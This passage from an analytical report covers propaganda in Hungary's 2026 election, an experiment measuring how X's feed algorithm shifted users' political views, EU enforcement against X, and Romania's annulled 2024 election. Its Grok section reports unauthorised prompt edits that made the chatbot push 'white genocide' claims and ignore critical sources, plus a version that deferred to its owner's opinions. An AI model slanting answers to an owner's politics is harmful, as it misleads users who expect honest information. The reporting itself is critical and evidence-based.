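Russia wanted Orbán to win, and several groups of researchers traced material to known Russian operations. One of these, Storm-1516, set up fake news sites to accuse Tisza politicians of crimes and also spread a claim that Magyar planned to bring back conscription, as Paternoster reported in *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary’s elections* (2026). Fidesz was making the same claim to a much larger audience. Facebook advertisements carried some of the fake articles to about 100,000 users, but even pro-government media ignored the articles. Another operation, Matryoshka, posted its false videos in English on X, which few Hungarians use for politics. Reuters' *Coordinated Telegram posts push pro-Orban narratives on eve of Hungary vote* (2026) described identical phrases appearing on several Telegram channels at once, and researchers attributed a significant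 share of the pro-Orbán material there to Russian or Russia-affiliated accounts.

Szilárd Teczár, a fact-checker at Lakmusz, told Desmarais that at least 90 percent of the campaign's disinformation was domestic, and that the share was higher when weighted by reach. This is an estimate, not a count, but the small audiences for the Russian material support it.

The evidence for a larger Kremlin plan to keep Orbán in power is weaker, since most reports of one relied on leaks or anonymous intelligence sources. The European Conservative's *No Evidence Behind Allegation of Russian Influence in Hungary Vote* quotes researchers at MCC Brussels, a think tank with ties to Fidesz, who objected that nobody had publicly shown a coordinated campaign able to shape the result. They were right on that narrow point. Lakmusz, which had no sympathy for Fidesz's campaign, also warned against exaggerating Russia's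 power.

### The end of paid political advertising

Until the autumn of 2025, Fidesz could buy attention online. In the first nine months of that year, government bodies, Fidesz politicians, friendly media and proxy groups spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Google's and Meta's platforms. That was 87 percent of all such spending in Hungary, according to *Why state sponsored disinformation can fail*, a study by the Budapest think tank Political Capital.

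Then Google stopped selling political advertisements throughout the European Union in September 2025, and Meta did the same on 6 October, just as a new EU regulation on political advertising took effect. The regulation requires labels showing who paid for an advertisement and restricts the use of personal data to choose who sees it, but it does not ban political advertising. Meta blamed "legal uncertainties". Ágnes Urbán, who runs Mérték, thinks both companies found it easier to leave the market than to build the required systems. Hungary's parliament had not passed the rules needed to apply the regulation, so the regulation alone might have changed little there.

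Fidesz's allies got round the ban where they could. The National Resistance Movement spent at least 24 million forints (€62,000) on Meta's platforms in the first month. In the constituency of the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, obscure Facebook pages advertised AI war videos to local voters. Meta usually removed such advertisements, but often after hundreds of thousands of people had seen them, and the advertiser could repost them. Fidesz also organised supporters into Facebook groups, one with more than 100,000 members, and asked them to like and share its posts. The ban also made political advertising harder for researchers to track, because Meta's public library of political advertisements no longer recorded what was running.

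Even so, the volume fell sharply. Tisza got more engagement than Fidesz, although some analysts had feared that extreme content would do best once nobody could pay for reach. Orbán's government had spent years building its lead in paid advertising, and two American companies removed most of that lead by changing their policies, without any involvement from Hungarian voters or courts. The change hurt the stronger side, but a future one might not.

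### The result of 12 April 2026

Tisza won 53.18 percent of the party-list vote, Fidesz and its small Christian Democrat partner 38.61 percent, and the radical-right Mi Hazánk (Our Homeland) 5.63 percent, according to the final count in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Turnout was 79.56 percent, the highest since the end of communism. Some reports give Tisza 55.8 percent and Fidesz 36.3 percent, but those figures leave out votes from abroad.

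Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats, more than the 133 it needed to change the constitution. Fidesz took 52 and Mi Hazánk 6. The system favours the largest party because 106 seats go to the winners of individual constituencies. D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026) reports that Tisza won 96 of those. It got 71 percent of all seats with 53 percent of the vote. Orbán conceded within hours.

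### Why Fidesz lost

Tisza won about 928,000 more list votes than Fidesz. To tie, Fidesz would have had to win over about 464,000 of Tisza's voters, or about 7 percent of everyone who voted. A single cause would need to have had a large effect to explain that margin.

The economy was stagnant, and voters complained of falling living standards and poor public services. In Lakmusz's *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026), Urbán said she had begun to doubt the power of propaganda after hearing the commentator Viktor Zsiday argue that economic data predict Hungarian elections and that propaganda changes little. His forecast of the Fidesz vote was good, but one good forecast is weak evidence. Many of the problems voters complained about had also existed at earlier elections, when Fidesz managed to blame them on Brussels, migrants or the financier George Soros and still won. Something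 must have made people less willing to accept that explanation in 2026.

The pardon scandal is a plausible cause of Fidesz's defeat. Fidesz had presented itself as the protector of children, and the scandal was simple to understand and hard to blame on foreigners. It also brought Magyar to prominence. Earlier opposition leaders had looked like certain losers, which discouraged even people who disliked Orbán. By June 2025, a Medián survey found that 53 percent of Hungarians thought Magyar competent to be prime minister, against 44 percent for Orbán, and that more people expected a Tisza win than a Fidesz win. Public television kept Magyar off its programmes for the last 18 months of the campaign, so he campaigned in person, visiting by his own count 700 towns and villages in two years.

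The advertising ban came in the autumn of 2025, so it cannot have created Tisza's lead. Tisza had won 30 percent of the vote in June 2024, and a year later more people expected a Tisza victory than a Fidesz one, while Fidesz was still outspending everyone online. The ban may have protected that lead. Urbán believes that Fidesz would otherwise have spent hundreds of millions or even billions of forints on advertisements attacking individual Tisza candidates, many of them unknown to voters. Nobody can now measure what effect those advertisements would have had, but record spending in 2024 had brought Fidesz less than it hoped for.

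Fidesz posted two to three times as much as Tisza on some social media platforms but got less engagement. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts over two months drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. Political Capital attributes Magyar's higher engagement to his livestreams and his habit of answering comments. But popular politicians get more engagement anyway, so his engagement may be as much a result of Tisza's lead as a cause of it.

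Fidesz also chose its message badly. It warned that a Tisza government would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine, a message that had helped it in 2022, weeks after the Russian invasion. But the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. In a Political Capital survey, 78 percent of government supporters believed that Ukraine and the West were trying to pull Hungary into the war, but 62 percent of the whole population rejected the idea. Leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials also let Magyar argue that Orbán was the one endangering the country's independence.

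Political Capital argues that Fidesz failed to adjust because it had come to believe its own propaganda. Friendly pollsters kept reporting a comfortable lead, and after the defeat a Fidesz politician admitted, "We deceived ourselves". Guriev and Treisman's model excludes this possibility because it assumes the ruler always knows the truth about himself. Self-deception fits Fidesz's behaviour, but losing parties often look deluded afterwards. It also explains a poor campaign better than it explains why voters had turned away two years earlier. Social Europe (2026) makes the same argument, but it summarises Political Capital's study and so adds no separate evidence.

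The AI videos apparently did little for Fidesz. In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March 2026, Krekó and colleagues found that 73 percent had seen AI-generated political content on social media, and 90 percent called its use in politics entirely unacceptable. Urbán thinks Fidesz started too early and too crudely, which taught people to recognise the technique before the campaign's last weeks. But 37 percent said manipulated content had fooled them at some point, and people who disapprove of a frightening video may still remember it. Nobody has measured whether the videos changed any votes.

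### Did propaganda matter?

One reading of the result is that media capture never mattered much. The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels’ False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) argues that a closed system would not have let the opposition win two-thirds of the seats, and that Orbán's peaceful departure shows Hungary was a normal democracy all along. The magazine is not neutral, since the Hungarian state had helped fund it, even paying for its business cards. But part of the argument is sound. The votes decided who governed, Orbán left office after losing, and anyone who had said he could not lose an election was wrong.

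The election shows that Hungary's formal democracy still worked, but not that citizens had a fair chance to learn what their government was doing, because a party that is popular enough can win an unfair contest. In 2022, ODIHR's election observers found that biased coverage and the lack of debates between the main candidates seriously limited voters' ability to make an informed choice. Guriev and Treisman's theory allows for a ruler to lose despite controlling the media, because living standards give the public some evidence about the ruler that propaganda cannot fully hide.

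On the opposite reading, the captured media kept Orbán in power for years after he would otherwise have lost. Péter Krekó, who directs Political Capital, points to 2022, when by his account more than half of voters believed that an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front. Such a widespread false belief is hard to explain without the media that spread it. But it may not have decided many votes, since people who already support a party tend to accept what it tells them. Fidesz also faced weak opponents in those years, under electoral rules it had shaped. Fülöp and Teczár conclude that an election result cannot prove either that disinformation works or that it fails.

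It is easier to defend the more limited claim that the media helped Fidesz win two-thirds of the seats, which it needed to rewrite the constitution and choose the Media Council alone. Media that moved only a few percent of voters could have turned a majority into two-thirds without changing who governed. The media also helped make Orbán look unbeatable, which mattered as long as no opponent looked able to govern. Once one did, the same outlets could keep Fidesz's supporters but persuaded few others. Almost 2.5 million people still voted for the party. After the election, Hungarians told Edwards that elderly relatives in villages were terrified because they had heard for years that a Magyar victory meant war.

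Most research on propaganda misses its effect on the people it angers. Urbán says that she and her colleagues studied the people who believed the propaganda and paid too little attention to those it angered. She now suspects that the angered people mattered more, especially the young, whom the propaganda may have pushed into politics. That would fit the record turnout, though turnout also rises when people think an election is close or important.

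### After the money stopped

The captured outlets got into trouble without any new law. State advertising dried up when the government changed, and by August 2026 Telex was describing a media empire that had begun to collapse. TV2, which earns money from entertainment, had quickly changed the tone of its news. Urbán expects most of the political websites and newspapers to close, because they never learned to attract paying readers. The media lawyer Gábor Polyák is less sure. He points out that Orbán's business allies made fortunes from public contracts and can keep their outlets going for as long as they want.

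The new government controls the public broadcaster's money and can change the law that governs it. Days after the election, public television finally invited Magyar to an interview, and he used it to promise an end to its "factory of lies". Polyák expects Tisza to create a new regulator and reorganise state television and radio. Tisza can do this alone because it has a two-thirds majority, which is also what let Fidesz capture state media. Political Capital warns against replacing one party's control with another's.

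The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law, is supposed to prevent that. It came fully into force on 8 August 2025 and requires member states to guarantee independent public media, distribute state advertising by open and fair criteria, disclose who owns media companies and assess how mergers affect the variety of news. Orbán's government challenged it at the EU's Court of Justice and took no steps to apply it. Nemeth found that by November 2025 the Act had changed nothing in these areas. The Act therefore contributed little, if anything, to the defeat, unlike the advertising regulation, which had a large unintended effect. Earlier complaints to Brussels had not helped much either. In 2019 Mérték and others argued that Hungary's state advertising was illegal state aid, and two years later the Commission took the preliminary view that it should reject the complaint.

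The Act is useful to the new government mainly on advertising and ownership, where Hungarian law had gaps. Nemeth judged that the existing law on public media already met the Act's requirements. That law required independence and balanced coverage throughout the years when the public broadcaster campaigned for Fidesz, but the council that was supposed to enforce it consisted entirely of Fidesz's nominees.

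## X: what a privately owned feed does to political opinion

In Hungary, researchers could count what the pro-government outlets earned and published, but they had no good way to measure the effect on people's opinions. On X, formerly Twitter, four researchers measured the feed's effect on opinions directly by randomly assigning users to different feeds. X is also simpler to control than the Hungarian media, because Elon Musk, who bought it in October 2022, can change how it ranks posts without bribing or regulating anyone. Since buying X, he has become a major political campaigner.

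### The experiment

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment that did not need X's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov. They asked which feed each person already used, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after those weeks.

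Participants received $2.50 for using their assigned feed and returning for the second survey. About 85 percent said they had used it always or most of the time. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded their feed, and 89 percent of those were on their assigned feed when it ran. The main results compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, so they slightly understate the effect on those who complied.

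The design amounts to two experiments. In the first, 580 of the 1,206 people who already used the chronological feed switched to the algorithm, and the other 626 kept the chronological feed. In the second, 1,841 of the 3,759 people who already used the algorithm switched it off.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
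|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican issues among top priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |

The Republican issues were those that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The investigations were the criminal cases against Donald Trump, then a candidate for president. None of the effects in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because the group that could switch the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on.

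Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into a single index. Switching on the algorithm moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the sample to about the 55th. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

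The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the relevant group had only about 1,200 people. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question and 1.8 to 13.0 for the Zelensky question. The combined index is more reliable than any one question because its result would be unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.004) and because using it leaves less room to pick out questions that happened to show an effect. The effect seems to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to be sure.

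### Why switching off did not undo it

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts each person would see under each setting. Gauthier and colleagues used a language model to label these posts by political leaning and type of account, and checked its labels against those of human readers. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feeds and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic ones. The share of liberal posts rose less, from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so participants still saw far more liberal than conservative material on average.

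The mix of accounts in the feed changed more. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4 to 51.6 percent. On average, posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

People who switched to the algorithm then began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, switching the algorithm on raised the following of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations and had no significant effect on the following of liberal activists. This is a little odd, because the algorithm had added about as many posts by liberal activists as by conservative ones. But posts by conservative activists increased more relative to their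 starting level, and perhaps the users who were open to these activists had followed fewer of them before.

Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had never switched. This could explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. Someone who has used it for years follows the activists it recommended and still sees their posts after turning it off.

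This explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison between two different groups. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on, used it and then turned it off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in personality, such as in how much they wanted to control what they saw. Users of the chronological feed had opted out of the default, so many had presumably used the algorithm before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out that the experiment cannot show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X, or whether its effect grows or fades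 after seven weeks.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Before this, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved thousands of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported the results in *Science* in 2023. Users spent much less time on both platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources did not detectably change opinions either.

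The two sets of results are compatible, because the Meta experiment on feeds tested only what happens when the algorithm is turned off. On X, turning it off had no effect either. If the algorithm mainly works by changing whom people follow, an experiment that turns it off years later will miss most of its effect.

Experiments in which people stop using a platform fit this explanation, since stopping also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, leaving it reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance.

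The studies' results may also differ for other reasons. X is a more political platform than Facebook or Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues asked about events in the news, and people may change their minds about these more easily than about the broader attitudes that the Meta researchers measured. Meta had also made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the feed that the researchers switched off differed somewhat from the usual one. The Meta researchers also depended on the company for access, an arrangement that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called "independence by permission".

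None of this shows that Facebook's algorithm changed opinions. To find out, researchers would need to study people who had been using Facebook without it, and few such people existed in 2020.

### Intent and votes

The X experiment does not show that Musk wanted the feed to favour conservatives. Software designed only to keep people on X would also promote whatever gets the most likes and replies, which in the summer of 2023 may have been conservative activism. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, takes this view in reactions that Science Media Centre Spain collected. He thinks the same kind of ranking could favour other politics in other countries.

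Twitter's history also suggests that at least some of the tilt in 2023 may predate Musk. When the company introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, later used this group to measure how much extra reach the algorithm gave to politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They published this a year before Musk bought the company, but nobody has compared the two periods with the same method.

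The experiment did not measure votes either. About 21 percent of US adults use X, according to a Pew survey that the philosopher Belén Laspra cites in the same collection. If all of them had reacted to the algorithm as the people who switched it on did, the 5.5-point effect on the Trump question would amount to slightly more than 1 percent of all adults. That is probably too high, since occasional users see less of the feed. The effect was also on opinions of a prosecution, and most of the people whose opinions changed were probably not Democrats to begin with, so it may have changed few votes.

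Laspra argues that X matters more than its user numbers suggest, because journalists and politicians use it heavily and bring topics from it into newspapers and parliaments. The experiment could not have detected this effect, since the people on the chronological feed read those newspapers too.

### What Musk has done with the ranking

The best-known report of Musk changing the feed for his own benefit is from February 2023, before the experiment. The newsletter *Platformer*, relying on unnamed employees and internal messages, reported that he was angry that his Super Bowl post had received fewer views than President Joe Biden's. According to the newsletter, engineers worked overnight to make the software multiply the score of his posts by 1,000. Many users found their feeds full of Musk's posts that week, and he posted that the company was making "adjustments" to the algorithm. He later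 called the article bogus and blamed it on a disgruntled employee.

In March 2023, Twitter published part of its source code. Readers soon found labels marking whether the author of a post was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to check that software changes did not favour one group, and they then deleted the labels. Nothing in the published code contradicted this, but the code left out the trained models and much of the data that determine what people see.

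Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, within about an hour of an assassination attempt on Trump at a rally. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, compared the reach of Musk's posts before and after that date. In a working paper, they reported that views of his posts had more than doubled, a larger rise than for the other prominent political accounts they examined, and suggested that X might have changed its algorithm in his favour. But the shooting and the endorsement also gave people strong reasons to read Musk's posts, which could explain the rise. Someone with access to X's internal records could tell the two explanations apart.

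Other parts of Musk's campaign are not in dispute. Federal filings show that he spent more than $250 million on helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024. He posted about the election many times a day to about 200 million followers, and after Trump won he spent several months in the government, in charge of cutting its costs. He also endorsed the radical-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) and interviewed its leader live on X in January 2025. The AfD got 20.8 percent of the vote in the German election the following month, about what it had been polling before he began supporting it. Political donations and endorsements are ordinary, although the scale of Musk's was unusual. They mean that the person who can change X's ranking in private now has an open interest in who wins elections.

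### Grok and Grokipedia

Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and has built it into X, where users can ask it about any post. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's instructions that day without authorisation, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process.

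It was the second such incident in three months. In February, Grok's instructions had told it to ignore sources saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI also blamed that incident on an unauthorised change. The company did not say who was responsible for the May change. People suspected Musk because he grew up in South Africa and had often made similar claims about the country, but this does not prove that he ordered the change.

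After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions so that outsiders could see future changes, and promised a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. In July, it added instructions encouraging Grok to make politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instructions. The same month, users noticed that a new version of Grok searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should match its maker's views, and changed the instructions again. Even if no one intended it, the owner's opinions had shaped the answers.

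Musk has also openly intervened in Grok's answers. When Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The *New York Times* put a standard set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September 2025 that by July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of them. Answers about government and the economy moved the most. These changes are better evidence of deliberate steering than anything known about the feed. Chatbots can change political opinions in conversation, but no experiment comparable to the one on X's feed has tested how these changes to Grok affected users.

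In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had long complained that Wikipedia was biased to the left. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers argue about changes in public. Many of the first articles were close copies of Wikipedia's. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that the articles Grok had changed more cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable much more often than Wikipedia did. These included a few dozen citations of a neo-Nazi forum, a small number among hundreds of thousands of articles. Grokipedia may matter more as material for other AI systems than for its own readers. In January 2026 the *Guardian* found that ChatGPT, a competitor's product, was citing it in some answers.

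### The European Union's cases against X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including risks to elections, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The European Commission, which enforces the act, opened a case against X in December 2023.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* describes the three breaches the Commission found. X's blue checkmark was deceptive because anyone could buy it, although it had once meant that Twitter had verified the account. X also kept an inadequate public database of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. The decision does not concern the political slant of the feed and does not require X to remove or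 promote any post.

X appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. In a statement that Bitdefender quoted, it complained of "an incomplete and superficial investigation" and of procedural errors that suggested "prosecutorial bias". *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that Musk and X.AI Holdings brought separate cases. ADF International (2026), a conservative legal group that supports X's appeal, calls the Act a censorship law. That is hard to reconcile with a decision about checkmarks, advertising records and data for researchers, though censorship may be a fairer worry about the Act's wider duties. The court has yet to rule on X's separate complaints about procedure.

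In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to join the case on X's side. It argued that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies that do not operate in the EU (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens, and that it had plenty of evidence for the court.

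X is contesting the fine but has agreed to change some of the practices that led to it. In July, the European Commission announced that X would improve its advertising database, give eligible researchers free access to public data and allow them to collect it automatically (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. If X keeps its promises, outsiders will find it easier to study which posts spread on the platform, but they will still not be able to see how X scores those posts.

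The Commission's investigation of the feed is still open after three years. In January 2026 the Commission extended it to cover X's move to a ranking system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The algorithm Gauthier and colleagues tested in 2023 is therefore probably no longer in use. On the same day, the Commission opened a second investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The immediate trigger was sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made Grok produce, rather than Grok's political answers.

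By early December 2026 the Commission had not decided the Grok case. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of the service and the Act relies on platforms to describe their own risks first. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot act firmly on plainly illegal images, it is unlikely to do better on disinformation, where the law is much less clear.

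In November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok for repeatedly showing users videos about self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranking. The findings concern users' mental health, and the Commission could cite TikTok's own risk assessments on that subject. A case about political slant would be harder to bring, because the Commission would first have to say what a politically neutral feed looks like.

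## Romania, 2024: an election annulled over an online campaign

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election because it found that an online campaign, mostly on TikTok, had distorted the vote. The authorities mainly suspected outsiders of manipulating the feed algorithm with coordinated accounts and hidden payments, whereas on X the suspicion falls on the owner, who can change the ranking himself.

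### From the first round to the rerun

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who admired Vladimir Putin's style of government, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 percent, more than two million votes. Polls had put him below 1 percent at the start of the month and at 10.6 percent on 20–21 November. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a centre-right liberal, in a run-off on 8 December. The Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes.

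The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) gives the official timeline of what followed. On 28 November the national defence council discussed intelligence reports of cyberattacks and of favourable treatment for one candidate on TikTok. On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the result after a recount. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified the reports, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, unanimously and on its own initiative. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024). The ruling allowed Iohannis to stay in office until a new president took the oath, but he resigned in February 2025, and Ilie Bolojan served as interim president until May.

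Pieńkowski (2024) pointed out in *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania’s Presidential Election* that the ruling did not bar Georgescu from running again. The electoral bureau barred him in March 2025, saying he had broken the rules of the first election, and the Constitutional Court upheld its decision. No criminal court had convicted him. The Constitutional Court had set a precedent in October 2024, when it excluded another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, over antisemitic and fascist statements. Her supporters then moved to Georgescu.

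George Simion, leader of the far-right party AUR, ran in May 2025 with Georgescu's support. He won 41 percent in the first round but lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 percent to 53.6. In the annulled round, Georgescu and Simion together had won about 37 percent. Fake accounts can hardly have created all of that support, though anger at the annulment may have added to Simion's vote in May.

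### What the campaign consisted of

Real supporters did part of the campaign's work. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had put a campaign hashtag in every video. It found that 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu, while most belonged to real people posting voluntarily. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), an independent investigation, found that Telegram channels served as an unofficial command centre. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), the main channel gave subscribers hashtags and emojis to use, and instructions for altering copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. Parties often organise volunteers, but not usually to evade a platform's checks.

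The best-documented irregularity is the money paid to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer with a background in cryptocurrency, paid such users $381,000 in the month before the vote, although Georgescu had declared that his campaign cost nothing. TikTok viewers can buy virtual coins and send them as gifts to livestreamers, and *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes how these gifts can pay for undisclosed political advertising.

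About 130 influencers also posted videos describing an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters filled in Georgescu's name. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* reported a pay rate of 400 lei (about €80) per 20,000 followers and said that most of the influencers had not known whom they were promoting. The ministry called the operation "identical" to one Russia had run in Ukraine.

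Later that December, the investigative site Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party (PNL), a member of the governing coalition, had paid for these videos (Kroet (2024), *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*). PNL's agency, Kensington Communication, denied promoting Georgescu and said that someone had changed its hashtag on the platform that recruited the influencers (Spotmedia, *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*). PNL may have paid for a campaign that others hijacked. Either way, the ministry had seen Russia's methods in a campaign funded by a governing party, and the judges annulled the election before the public knew who had funded it.

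The evidence of fake accounts is less clear. The Romanian Intelligence Service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. The service found that the accounts shared no internet addresses and took this as a sign of careful concealment, but unconnected people would also have separate addresses. According to the ministry's note, nobody had identified artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, and the surge to hundreds of millions of views came after 25 November, when people had already voted.

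TikTok (2024) listed the networks it had removed. One, run from Romania, had 78 accounts and 1,781 followers and promoted Georgescu. Another, run from Turkey, eventually came to 27,217 accounts, with about three followers each. It mainly promoted AUR and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu. A company that sells fake engagement had posted comments from these accounts, but TikTok did not know who had directed the work. TikTok also removed small networks promoting PNL, the Social Democrats and the independent Mircea Geoană.

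*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report from the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, challenged the Romanian account. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, the report cited a statement in which TikTok told EU officials that it knew of no evidence for the 25,000-account network, either from its own checks or from anyone else. That statement is consistent with the removal of the larger network, which mostly promoted another party. However, a French government report, summarised in Spotmedia's *France*, concluded that several thousand coordinated accounts had artificially raised Georgescu's visibility.

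### Did Russia direct it?

The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) described at length Russia's motive and its record of interfering elsewhere, but offered no specific evidence about Georgescu's campaign. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) attributed cyberattacks on election systems to an unnamed state and said that login details had appeared on Russian cybercrime platforms. Such attacks could disrupt an election but don't show who promoted Georgescu on TikTok. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a hostile reading of the declassified notes, correctly says they contain no concrete proof that Russia directed the campaign.

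In May 2025 the French site Mediapart went further, citing French officials and intelligence sources to report that Russia's foreign intelligence service had coordinated the cyberattacks and led a wider interference campaign (Romania Insider's *Romania reportedly holds hard evidence of Russian interference in 2024 presidential elections*). This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the sources are anonymous. bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* instead treats the PNL payments as a reason to look for a domestic explanation, a protest vote against the established parties. A protest vote is plausible, but PNL's money does not explain Peșchir's payments or the network run from Turkey, so it does not rule out Russian involvement.

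### How many votes it changed

The Romanian Intelligence Service wrote that the campaign for Georgescu had "managed to ensure his victory". Its evidence was that he rose in the polls as the campaign intensified. But a candidate who is gaining support for other reasons also attracts more posts and views, and the polls had missed much of Georgescu's support even three days before the vote. Nobody compared voters who had seen the videos with similar voters who had not.

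Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. He would have missed the run-off if roughly one in six of his voters had stayed at home. Winning him that many votes would be a large effect for a few weeks of videos, but Peșchir's payments and the influencers' millions of followers make it hard to rule out. The race for second place was so close that a tiny effect could have changed who faced him in the run-off.

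### What investigators had established by late 2026

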